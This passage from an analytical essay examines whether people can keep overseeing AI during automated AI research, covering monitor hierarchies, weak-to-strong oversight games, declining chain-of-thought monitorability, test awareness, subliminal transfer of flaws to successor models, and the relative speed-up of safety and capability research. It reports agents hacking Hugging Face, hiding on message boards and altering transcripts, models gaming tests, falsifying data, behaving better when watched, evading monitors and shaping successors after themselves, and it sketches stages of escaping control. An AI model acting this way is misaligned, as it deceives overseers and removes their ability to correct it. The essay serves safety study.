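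Reviewers must also be able to recognise any fault in the work they sample. METR says that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If there were 50,000, about 2.4 percent used the message board, and a random sample of 200 would almost certainly have included at least one that did. But if each transcript ran to a million tokens, 20 people would need about three months to read the whole sample.

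Teams can instead concentrate on the riskiest work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* suggests that some projects already do. In projects that merge changes without review, 25 percent of AI-written bug fixes go unreviewed, as do 41 percent of AI-written code reorganisations and 69 percent of AI-written tests. Reviewing selectively saves a lot of effort if the team judges the risks correctly. But tests may be a poor place to save effort, because teams rely on them to check everything else. An AI system that weakens a test, by accident or on purpose, makes later faults harder to find.

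When people review decisions, they approve a few important steps, such as starting a large training run or giving agents access to new systems. This works if people can list those steps in advance, if the agents can't take them without approval, and if the reviewers have evidence that doesn't come only from the system asking for permission. None of these conditions held in the attack on Hugging Face, since the agents never asked anyone for approval. OpenAI did make one such decision when it approved the restart on 7 July, after fixing the vulnerability it had found. But the agents still sought out unofficial channels, and they had a new message board the next day.

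Checking works best when a result is much easier to check than to produce, and formal mathematics comes closest to this ideal. In a language such as Lean, a program verifies every step of a proof, so nobody has to read thousands of lines of argument. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but reading a short statement is far less work than reading a whole proof. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes what appears to be the DeepMind experiment, in which the checker accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition. In another study, auditors rejected 19 of 44 proofs that had passed the computer's check, because the proofs used a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. Careful checks on definitions and placeholders would catch such tricks.

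Reviewers can save effort in a similar way on some AI research. If an AI system proposes a faster way to train models, people can run the method, time it and compare the test scores without following every line of the code. But those checks would not show whether the method also made the resulting model more likely to deceive. To find that out, someone would have to think to look for it and have a reliable way to measure it.

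## AI systems supervising other AI systems

If AI systems write thousands of times more than people can read, other AI systems will have to do most of the reading. Companies have already begun to work this way. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AI monitors check everything that Astra does with software tools, including its written reasoning. Inside the company, the monitors also page people who can stop the work. Google DeepMind's safety plan, which Lermen cites, proposes a hierarchy in which monitors that need little computing power pass uncertain cases to more capable ones. People see only summaries and the cases that reach the top.

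### One piece of work on its way up

Suppose an AI agent spends the equivalent of a working day on making training cheaper. It writes 500,000 tokens and, along the way, switches off a security log that slows its experiments. The record might travel like this:

1. The agent's actions and written reasoning go into a transcript. Anything the model worked out without writing it down is already missing.
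2. A small, cheap monitor reads the transcript and scores how suspicious it looks. The company trusts it to share people's idea of what is suspicious. If it takes the disabled log for a routine setting, nobody looks again.
3. If the score is high enough, a stronger model rereads the flagged passage. It finds the agent's note that the change is temporary and has to judge whether that is true. The company trusts this model to be neither fooled by the agent nor inclined to protect it.
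4. Another model condenses this project and 200 others into one page. The entry reads "training cost down 3 percent, all checks passed", which is true of the checks that ran.
5. A manager reads the page and approves the new method, with no way of telling from the page what the earlier readers left out.

AI supervisors sometimes lose information in practice. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) found that monitors quite often detected odd behaviour but didn't rate it suspicious enough to flag. METR's AI readers also lost information when they studied the Hugging Face attack.

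The number of cases that reach people depends on how the monitors grade them. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had it redo, in a simulation, the last step of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor raised 34 flags for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling monitoring systems, and flagged minor problems in 13.6 percent of tasks. Lermen's 10,000 agents would do about 1.7 million days of research every day. If each day of research drew as many flags as one of those tasks, people would face about 1,100 serious flags and 230,000 minor ones daily. A staff of 1,000 could investigate all the serious flags but few of the minor ones, so the disabled log would reach a person only if the monitor graded it as serious. A day of research involves far more than one step of a coding task, so the real numbers could be much higher.

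### Can a weaker system judge a stronger one?

The hierarchy needs AI overseers that people can rely on, but Lermen points out that building such an overseer is itself a goal of safety research. A company that can't tell whether its research agents are trustworthy also can't tell whether to trust the models that supervise them. Using the newest model to supervise copies of itself makes this worse, because the copies share blind spots and might share aims. Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved challenge and note that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee.

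One option is to have an older, weaker model oversee the newer one. People have had longer to study the older model, and it is less capable of elaborate deception. It may be a good enough overseer if judging work is easier than doing it, just as someone who couldn't solve a crossword can still check the completed grid against the clues. Researchers can partly measure how far this holds.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models of different strengths play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". They rated the players with Elo scores, which come from chess and turn the difference between two ratings into a chance of winning:

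chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

H and G are the two players' ratings at that game. Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven. Each model received one rating as Guard and another as Houdini. Engels and colleagues compared these two ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The comparison showed how much general ability helped in each role.

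| Game | What the Guard has to do | Who gained more from general ability | Guard's success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy among the players through discussion and votes | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Guard | 9.4% |

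Debate has the best result, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The weaker side could not supervise reliably across a gap of this size in any of the games. The percentages are projections from lines fitted to the game results, and they already assume that the overseers divide the gap into the best number of steps.

Dividing the gap means building a chain of supervisors. A trusted model oversees one that is slightly stronger, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The table below applies the formula to invented cases in which each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles.

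| Guard's advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability | Gap in general ability | Success in one step | Success with the best number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 points | 9% | 9% (one step) |
| None | 1,000 points | 0.3% | 0.3% (one step) |
| 600 points | 400 points | 76% | 83% (two steps) |
| 600 points | 1,000 points | 9% | 62% (six steps) |

A chain of supervisors therefore helps only when catching misbehaviour is easier than hiding it. Even then, success falls as the gap widens. In the last case, it also falls from 62 to 9 percent if the company skips the intermediate models and goes straight to the strongest one. A fast transition would make skipping them tempting, because the company has to train and test each one before relying on it.

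Shorter AI generations would also expose people to the risk of failed oversight more often. Engels and colleagues give a formula for the cumulative risk, assuming that each round of oversight has the same chance of failing and that one failure is permanent. If that chance is 5 percent per generation, the probability of still being in control drops below half after 14 generations. That takes 14 years if a generation lasts a year, but about 19 months if it lasts six weeks.

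The percentages from the four games are weak evidence about any real company. Engels and colleagues told the models to play the villain, and they treated the steps in a chain as independent, although a fault that one overseer misses could weaken the next. The hidden faults in Backdoor Code were also often obvious to people. The general pattern, that stronger monitors catch more and stronger agents escape notice more often, is more believable because METR found it again in 2026 with software tasks. When monitors couldn't see an agent's reasoning, the ratio between the two models' abilities helped predict the result. METR used a small set of tasks and calls the work early-stage.

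Overseers may also be able to make up for some of the gap. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that a weak monitor supervised a strong agent better when it had more computing time. The benefit was larger if the monitor could read the agent's reasoning. But during an intelligence explosion, the same chips could be running more research agents, so a company would have to slow its research somewhat to do the extra checking.

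### Reading a model's reasoning

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they act or answer. Monitorability is how well a reader can tell what a model is doing from this text and the model's actions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, explains why the text has been so useful. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which can do only a limited number of steps of thinking before producing the next token, so they have to use their own text as working memory for a long chain of steps. People can usually read this text because the models learned to write from people.

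Models also tend to write down their reasoning when they don't need to. Companies have mostly rewarded them for results, not for how the reasoning looks, so training has given them little reason to make it look innocent. Models that cheat have often written something like "Let's hack" first. Korbak and colleagues add that this written reasoning has helped researchers find broken tests and notice undesirable goals before a model acted on them.

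Guan and colleagues scored monitors by multiplying the share of target behaviour they caught by the share of other cases they correctly let through. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25. Monitors that saw only a model's reasoning did much better than those that saw only its actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. In METR's tests with GPT-5 as the agent, access to the reasoning raised the average catch rate from 52 to 80 percent.

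Korbak and colleagues warn that several developments could end this:

- Training that rewards only correct results may, with enough of it, make the text drift away from readable language.
- If developers reward reasoning for being short or inoffensive, the model may learn to write what earns the reward, whatever it is actually doing.
- Even if developers grade only the final answers, a habit of pleasing the grader can spread to the reasoning, because the same model writes both.
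- New designs could let a model do more of its thinking internally, so that it no longer has to write anything down.

Guan and colleagues found that more training by trial and error did not materially reduce monitorability in their tests, and they were not particularly worried by the trends.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information, and when OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a further finding that monitorability was significantly lower at most output lengths even when the monitor also saw Astra's actions. Astra was also far better than Sol at controlling what its reasoning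 looked like, scoring 60.9 percent on that measure to Sol's 16.1 percent, according to Forkast.

Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can complete this way may have become about ten times longer. In these cases, a monitor can check only the model's actions. OpenAI expects this to be enough to catch many highly destructive acts, but not deliberately poor safety research, which would look like honest mistakes.

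OpenAI gave several reasons for releasing Astra anyway. Most of the worrying results came from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, so misbehaviour that needs long reasoning should still be visible. It also concluded that Astra behaves better than Sol, partly because the monitor in the coding simulation raised 53 percent fewer serious flags for Astra. That comparison is weaker than it looks because the monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning, and a model whose reasoning reveals less could receive fewer flags without behaving any better.

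Other evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol doesn't have this weakness. OpenAI gave both models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden shortcut. Sol made a substantial attempt to exploit the shortcut in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra did so in none. Astra is probably better behaved, but people have also become less able to check whether it is.

OpenAI is still investigating why Astra gained so much control over its reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward the reasoning directly, and quite confident that the model's design is not the cause. The control grew especially during training by trial and error, which Guan and colleagues had found did not harm monitorability in earlier models. Safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) still worry about the design, which uses looped Transformers that can run the same layers several times before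 producing the next token. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

Automated research could speed up the loss of readable reasoning. Lermen argues that AI systems doing research might adopt methods that make reasoning unreadable because they are looking for efficiency. Writing out every step in words takes computing time, so a design that reasons without words could look like a clear improvement.

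*Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year, reading models' reasoning will very probably no longer work for the purposes companies now rely on it for. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one new model, but OpenAI's own warning is similar. It expects that if later generations show similar declines, it will soon have much less confidence that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

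According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), a company that wanted to base a safety argument on chain-of-thought monitoring would have to show that its models will keep reasoning in readable text, or that another model can reliably translate their reasoning. It would also need evidence that its models couldn't cause a catastrophe without written reasoning. Astra's progress at working without written reasoning makes that harder to show.

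Guan and colleagues offer two partial remedies. A smaller model that reasons for longer can often match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor, though it costs more to run. Asking a model follow-up questions and reading its reasoning about them also helped with monitoring. Both methods depend on models continuing to write readable reasoning.

### Models that recognise a test

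Companies test how a new model behaves before deploying it. The results can mislead if the model can detect that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that AI systems typically detect when they are being tested and behave better during those tests.

A more capable model can appear safer because it is better at recognising tests. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 2 percent of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises one test in ten, testers measure a rate of 1.8 percent. If its successor recognises nine in ten, they measure 0.2 percent and may conclude that behaviour has improved ninefold, although the rate in real use is still 2 percent.

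Recent models often mention suspecting that they are being tested. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed this evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found much higher rates in its own scenarios. At the same reasoning setting, the rate was 41.1 percent for Astra and 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. At Astra's highest setting, it was 50.6 percent. In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in 0.17 percent of runs, compared with 36 percent for Sol. Because Astra suspected a test so often and Apollo had little time for the work, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence that the model was aligned.

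OpenAI tried to check whether the models' awareness of being tested explained its results. When it excluded the coding tasks in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check misses any suspicions the models didn't write down.

More realistic tests can be harder for a model to recognise as tests. OpenAI built a simulation from real past work. When a model had to pick out the original from a pair, it chose the simulated version 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. But ordinary coding tasks offer few chances to do something catastrophic, and a scenario that offers one is more likely to look staged. If a new model arrives every few weeks, testers also have less time to invent scenarios that it won't recognise.

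Awareness of being tested can also make a model look less safe than it is. Lermen cites research in which reasoning models gave more unsafe answers when they thought they were in a test. When it tested Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute could not tell how much the model's suspicion that its environment was simulated affected its behaviour. The Institute noted that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope. A model that mistakes the real world for a test could do harm it would otherwise avoid.

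### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research studies activations, the numbers a model computes internally, so it doesn't depend on what the model writes. One of its tools is a probe, a simple program trained on examples to detect when a particular idea is active inside the model.

Probes can detect evaluation awareness that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal. Lermen reports that when Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos Preview model, the model mentioned being tested in about 1 percent of transcripts, while probes detected awareness in 29 percent. When Anthropic suppressed the internal pattern associated with awareness, misbehaviour rose modestly. This suggests that the pattern affected how the model acted, and that the ordinary tests had made it look somewhat safer than it was.

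The 29 percent is an estimate, because there is no independent record of what the model "knew" to check the probe against. A probe also detects only what researchers thought to look for. They can build one for test awareness because they can collect examples of it, but they have no confirmed examples of an advanced model secretly planning to escape their control.

Korbak and colleagues judged in 2025 that interpretability would need further breakthroughs before it could provide reliable, practical tools for overseeing AI agents. OpenAI is now investigating monitors based on activations as an alternative to reading Astra's reasoning, and METR is exploring probes that detect when a model is thinking about being tested. Researchers may also have to rebuild and recheck their probes for each new model, because its activations can differ from its predecessor's. With a new model every six weeks,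 they could still be doing this work when the next one arrives.

Even after a reliable detection, people would still have to decide what to do. Lermen notes that people can find misaligned intent without knowing how to fix its cause, and that false alarms make people complacent. If a probe showed that a model had recognised every test it passed as a test, staff would know not to trust the results, but they would still have to find out how the model behaves when it believes it isn't being tested.

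## How a flaw can pass to successors and become uncorrectable

A flaw that the monitors miss does limited damage if it stays in one system, because the company will eventually replace that system. In the feedback loop, however, the flawed system helps build its replacement. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors, and Ord warns that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all later ones.

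### Four ways to pass on a flaw

Suppose an AI system has learned to make its work look finished instead of finishing it. The company doesn't know this and has the system help build the next one. Each part of that work could pass on the flaw:

- *Training data.* The system writes worked solutions for its successor to imitate. Some skip a difficult step and cover the gap with a confident summary, so the successor learns to do the same.
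- *Reward design.* It writes the program that scores the successor's attempts during training. The program gives full marks to reports that sound complete, and training strengthens whatever earns full marks.
- *Evaluation code.* It writes the tests that decide whether the successor is ready. They look for the same signs of completeness, so the successor passes.
- *Research advice.* When staff ask which experiments deserve scarce computing time, it ranks a slow check for unfinished work near the bottom.

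This can happen without intent, but a system with aims of its own could also do it deliberately. Deliberate errors would be harder to catch because the system could put them where nobody looks, whereas accidental ones turn up throughout the work. Faulty evaluation code is especially dangerous in both cases. A good test can expose bad training data, but if the same system shaped both, the bad data may pass. The successor then writes data and tests for the generation after it.

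The fictional scenario *AI 2027* depicts the deliberate version. In a passage that *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) quotes, a system called Agent-4 is researching how to build Agent-5 and needs to work out "how to make Agent-5 aligned to Agent-4". The story is not evidence that a real system would try this. *Alignment Pretraining* turns the passage into a test question in which a model designing its successor must choose between its developers' goals and its own.

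### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An obvious defence is to read the training data and remove anything suspicious. Experiments on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from data that seem to have nothing to do with them, suggest that this may not be enough. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

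1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They trained a "student", which started as a copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student never saw the instruction about cats.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each.

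Students trained this way often name the cat, but how often depends heavily on the training method. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test in which a student named the cat 87 percent of the time when training adjusted only a very small add-on to the model, and 3 percent of the time when it adjusted the whole model.

The original explanation depends on the teacher and student starting out nearly identical. When the student adjusts its internal numbers to imitate the teacher's lists, the adjustment also makes it more like the teacher in other ways, including the love of cats. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the mathematical argument covers only a single step of training and does not guarantee that the effect persists over many steps.

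*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed between models built on the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find exceptions. They used small models whose training histories they could compare. They counted a run as a transfer if the student gave the teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than any student in a control group.

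| How teacher and student were related | Runs with transfer | Typical rise in the animal's probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same random starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

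A flaw can therefore pass between models that don't share a base model, but the transfer is far weaker. A company could largely prevent this kind of transfer by training each new model from scratch instead of updating the same one. Updating is quicker, however, so the fastest way to produce successors is also the most exposed to inherited flaws.

Switching to a new base model would not prevent every transfer of a preference. Feng and colleagues describe a related effect in which the teacher answers ordinary questions instead of listing numbers. Its preference can then pass even to other kinds of model, after filters have removed every mention of what the teacher prefers. The text seems to keep faint traces of the preference, which people and AI readers can often find if they look.

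Number lists can also pass on more worrying traits than a love of cats. Dubiński and colleagues altered a teacher to cheat at a chess game it could win only by hacking. Students trained on its number lists tried to hack in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student did the same for 23.5 percent of such prompts and never for prompts with male names. A flaw that appears only under a particular condition is hard to detect, because testers have to find the condition first.

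The students always showed what they picked up less strongly than their teachers did. In several of these experiments, Dubiński and colleagues had to show the student the teacher's probabilities for each next token, as well as the tokens it chose, to get strong transfer. But developers commonly train models on such probabilities. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment can pass on even when the student writes all the training text and the teacher only supplies likelihoods for it. Developers then have no teacher-written text to filter, so safety depends on whether the teacher is aligned.

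Testing the student for the teacher's known faults may not be enough either. In experiments with favourite colours and other traits, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than the one its teacher had.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile by-product of LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. They found the effect strongest with medium-sized add-ons and absent when they trained the whole model. Feng and colleagues attribute part of this result to the learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment is. When they tuned it for each add-on size, the smallest add-ons passed on the preference most strongly. Training the whole model can also pass on the preference, but it needs far more data. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer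 when they trained a whole model, though a very small one.

Nief and colleagues also showed that the preference can depend on context. One student trained with a standard opening instruction named the wolf in 50.4 percent of answers with that instruction but only 12.9 percent without it, close to the untrained model's 8.9 percent. This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to pass on a trait, but a test that omits or changes the instruction could also miss a trait that was passed on.

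None of these experiments followed a company's whole training process from one generation to the next, and the researchers deliberately gave the teacher models their traits. The results are good evidence that clean-looking data can carry a flaw, but they provide little information about how often a serious flaw would survive everything else that goes into a new model.

### The odds over many generations

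The risk of an inherited flaw adds up over the generations, just as the risk of failed oversight does. If each generation has an independent chance p of a serious flaw that nobody corrects, the chance of having none after n generations is

(1 − p)^n

The risk p depends on how often serious flaws arise and how often people miss them. If one generation in five has a serious flaw and checks catch 90 percent of these, p is 2 percent, and the chance of nine generations in a row without a missed flaw is about 83 percent. If hurried checks catch only half, p rises to 10 percent, and the chance falls to about 39 percent.

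Nobody has measured p for real AI systems, and the generations would not be independent. The next table shows how much that could matter.

| Risk in each generation | Chance of nine clean generations |
|---|---|
| 2% every time | 83% |
| 10% every time | 39% |
| Rises from 2% to 18% in equal steps | 38% |
| Starts at 10% and halves each time | 81% |
| Equally likely to be 0% every time or 20% every time | 57% |

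The risk could rise because each system is harder to understand than the last and people have less time to study it. The risk could fall if people learned from each generation and used trustworthy systems to check the next. If it fell fast enough, the total risk would stay limited however many generations followed. In the case where the risk halves each generation, the chance of never having an uncorrected flaw stays at about 81 percent even over hundreds of generations.

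The last row assumes a shared cause: the company's safety method either works every time or has the same weakness every time, and nobody knows which. The average risk per generation is still 10 percent, but the chance of nine clean generations is higher than with independent risks because the failures are concentrated in the bad case. If the method has the weakness, the chance of nine clean generations is only about 13 percent, and repeating the same checks won't help.

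The formula also treats a flaw as permanent once it escapes correction. If a later test can still find the flaw and people can still act on the result, the outlook is better than calculated here.

### Going back, retraining and pausing

Developers who find a serious flaw today can return to an earlier model, retrain the current one or pause. Lermen argues that they might not be able to do any of these with a strongly superhuman misaligned system. Even with much less capable systems, each remedy depends on things that a company could lose.

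A company can return to a model without the flaw only if it has stored a copy from before the flaw appeared and has records that show when that was. A capable system with access to the copy and the records could alter them, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to alter their transcripts.

Reverting to an earlier system would also be hard for a company that depends on its AI workforce. Suppose each generation doubles the work AI can do on the same chips, a flaw enters in the third generation, and staff discover it in the ninth. The last system without the flaw is the second, which does only 1/128 as much work as the ninth. By reverting to it, the company would lose more than 99 percent of its AI labour, perhaps including the labour that defends its computers against attack. Managers might well decide to patch the ninth generation instead, without being sure that the patch would remove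 the flaw.

To fix a flaw, developers have to retrain the system, which requires clean data, sound reward programs and tests they can trust. They also have to understand the cause well enough not to reproduce it. If the flawed system wrote most of the training code, and the people who once understood that code have lost the skill, the company may have to ask the same system for help. If the system can recognise tests, retraining could also teach it to hide the flaw during testing instead of removing the flaw.

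A pause gives time for either remedy, but it requires an off switch that the system can't block, and people or older systems able to run essential services in the meantime. Lermen describes how the switch might stop working. At first, a misaligned system feeds its overseers false data but still runs in one company's data centres, so staff could shut it down if they knew they should. Once it has obtained money and rented computers elsewhere, people would have to shut down several sites at once. If it then broke into other AI companies' data centres, only coordinated action would stop it. In the final stage, it would control robots that maintain its data centres and secure their power supply, and people would have no realistic way to regain control.

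Some of the early steps have happened separately. In controlled tests, for example, AI systems have copied an open model's weights to a new server and started the model there. The later stages assume far better hacking and robotics than exist now, so the sketch is more a reason to keep the first stage recoverable than a forecast of the last stage.

A rival could make a pause hard to choose even while it remained possible. Ord notes that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. In the accelerating worked example, a leader three months ahead at the original pace has about 1.6 times the rival's software quality. By month 17, the same lead means about 16 times the rival's quality. But if the leader pauses and the rival continues on the same path, the rival will still catch up in three months. A much larger advantage in ability may therefore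 give the leader no more time for repairs than a small one did, and the leader has much more to lose by pausing to make them.

### Could developers catch every flaw?

Careful developers would check any new system built on an old one. They can have people or older models write some of the tests, use teacher models with a different base model from the student's, and compare each student model with a control. They can also repair many of the faults they find. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that automated researchers found training methods that significantly reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, and that the best methods also worked on a test held back from development.

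This objection is serious because it shows that a flaw passes to successors only if it survives every check and repair. But public tests could already measure the ten failures, and no such test exists for a hidden aim that a system would act on only after gaining real power. The variety of checks also matters more than their number, since five tests that miss the same flaws protect little better than one. Developers are therefore best placed to stop a flaw from being passed on when they have time to build independent checks, and a fast transition would leave them little time.

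*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI able to improve itself would not necessarily change in ways people would like. If it had a misaligned aim, it would judge each proposed change by that aim, and so would have no reason to count the aim as a flaw.

### Salib's argument that AI would not want to improve itself

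The law professor Peter Salib objects in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that a misaligned system would have the same reason to fear a more capable successor as people have, since the successor might pursue different aims and push it aside.

A system may not further its own aims by copying them into a successor. Suppose a system values only the paper clips it makes itself, and it builds a better system with the same rule. The two then compete for metal, and the successor wins because it is more capable.

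Even if an AI system and its successor shared the same reward program, they could learn different aims from it. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI earned rewards for opening chests and needed keys to do so. It learned to collect keys, and kept collecting them even when there were far more keys than chests. Similarly, a system rewarded for making paper clips might come to value bending metal, while its successor might find that casting was faster and come to value that instead. The first system couldn't simply copy its learned aim into its successor, because that aim is spread across billions of numbers that nobody can yet interpret.

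Salib concludes that aligning a successor is about as hard for an AI as it is for people. The outcome depends on the order in which AI gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and solving alignment. He thinks recognising the danger is easiest and solving alignment hardest. If so, systems would hold off on improving themselves until they had solved alignment, and progress would stall for a time around human level, "at least if AIs have their way". He adds that AIs might cooperate better than people do to avoid an arms race.

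The argument weakens the assumption that any capable system would rush to improve itself. But a system that writes careless data or tests still passes on its flaws by accident, whether or not it has any view about successors. At present, companies also choose to build the next system, and their current one can't prevent this without refusing or sabotaging the work, which would itself be a serious failure of control. If a successor is coming anyway, a misaligned system has a reason to influence it, because a successor that imperfectly shares its aims may suit it better than one built entirely to someone else's.

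An AI that solved alignment would lose its reason to delay improving itself, but people would be no safer. Salib himself rates the danger as high if AI solves alignment before it recognises the risk, since it could then improve itself without pause. The successor would be aligned with the AI that built it, as in the *AI 2027* story, and that AI's aims might be far from what people want.

A system might also not mind being replaced. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) gave models influence over how a successor was built. The original models left the successor's design to the operator in 96 percent of responses. Versions trained to identify with something a successor could share, such as a goal or a set of preferences, went against the operator's instruction and made the successor a continuation of themselves in 43 to 48 percent of responses. Because researchers trained that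 sense of identity into them, the result doesn't show what an ordinary model would do. But it suggests that whether a system treats its successor as a rival depends on what it identifies with, and that Salib's argument applies best to a system that cares specifically about its own survival.

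## Whether safety research would speed up as much as capability research

Developers need tests and monitors that work on each new system so that they can catch a flaw before it passes to a successor. Safety researchers have to produce these in time, and AI would speed up their work too. People's chances of keeping control depend on how much AI speeds up safety research compared with capability research.

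The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems help build more capable ones. In the safety loop, people use AI systems that are safe to rely on to improve safety methods, assess risks and hold back development where necessary, which lets them safely use more capable systems. The safety loop has to outpace or restrain the capability loop. Ord expects self-improvement to speed up work that creates risks more than it speeds up safety research and deliberation inside companies, but he gives no figures. Chan and colleagues leave open the possibility that AI will also accelerate safety research.

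### Comparing the two speed-ups

Suppose AI can do 95 percent of capability work and 70 percent of safety work, measured by the time people used to spend on it. It does its part 20 times as fast as they did, and people do the rest at the old pace. If s is the automated share and k is the speed-up of that share, a project takes (1−s) + s/k of its former time. The total speed-up is therefore

1 / ((1−s) + s/k)

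Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1 / (0.05 + 0.0475), or about 10 times, for capability research and 1 / (0.30 + 0.035), or about 3 times, for safety research.

Most of the difference comes from the work left to people. In a project that used to take 100 days, people's part still takes five days in capability research and 30 in safety research. Faster AI does little to shorten those 30 days. If k, the speed-up on AI's part of the work, rose from 20 to 1,000, capability research would go about 20 times as fast as it originally did, but safety research only 3.3 times. The total speed-up can never exceed 1/(1−s), where s is the share of the work AI does. That limit is 3.3 when AI does 70 percent of the work, 10 when it does 90 percent and 100 when it does 99 percent. Capability research has no such limit once AI does all of it.

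Safety research could speed up less than capability research and still finish in time, because it may have less work left to do. Suppose the next dangerous level of capability is five years away at the old pace, and preparing for it takes two years of safety work. Without AI's help, the safety work finishes three years early. With the speed-ups above, capability research reaches that level in 5.8 months and the safety work takes eight months, so it finishes about two months late. If the preparation needed only one year of work at the old pace, it would take four months and finish in time.

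The formula assumes that every project needs the same tasks in the same proportions, that people and AI don't work at the same time, and that the tasks don't get harder. Researchers could exceed the speed-up it predicts by changing how they work. If an automated test made half of people's remaining safety work unnecessary, the speed-up would rise from 3 to about 5.4, or to about 7.4 if it made two thirds unnecessary. Capability researchers could drop tasks too, but they would gain less, because halving the 5 percent of work left to people would raise their speed-up from about 10 to 14.

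Dropping a task is also riskier in safety research, because the model may look just as good even if the task mattered. When capability researchers skip a step that mattered, they usually find out because the new model scores worse. By the formula, safety researchers who skip such a step have sped up, although they have done less of the work.

### How much safety work can people score?

The shares of 95 and 70 percent are invented. The real shares depend largely on how well people can judge the results, because developers train models on scores and need a way to tell whether to trust their output. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes three ways of judging research, and safety and capability research both use all three.

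| How people judge the work | Example from capability research | Example from safety research |
|---|---|---|
| By a number | Error in predicting internet text | How often a model flatters users or cheats |
| By experiments and what they mean | Choosing the next experiment and explaining a surprising result | Studying how behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations |
| By argument alone | An overall plan for building advanced AI | The overall case that a system is safe |

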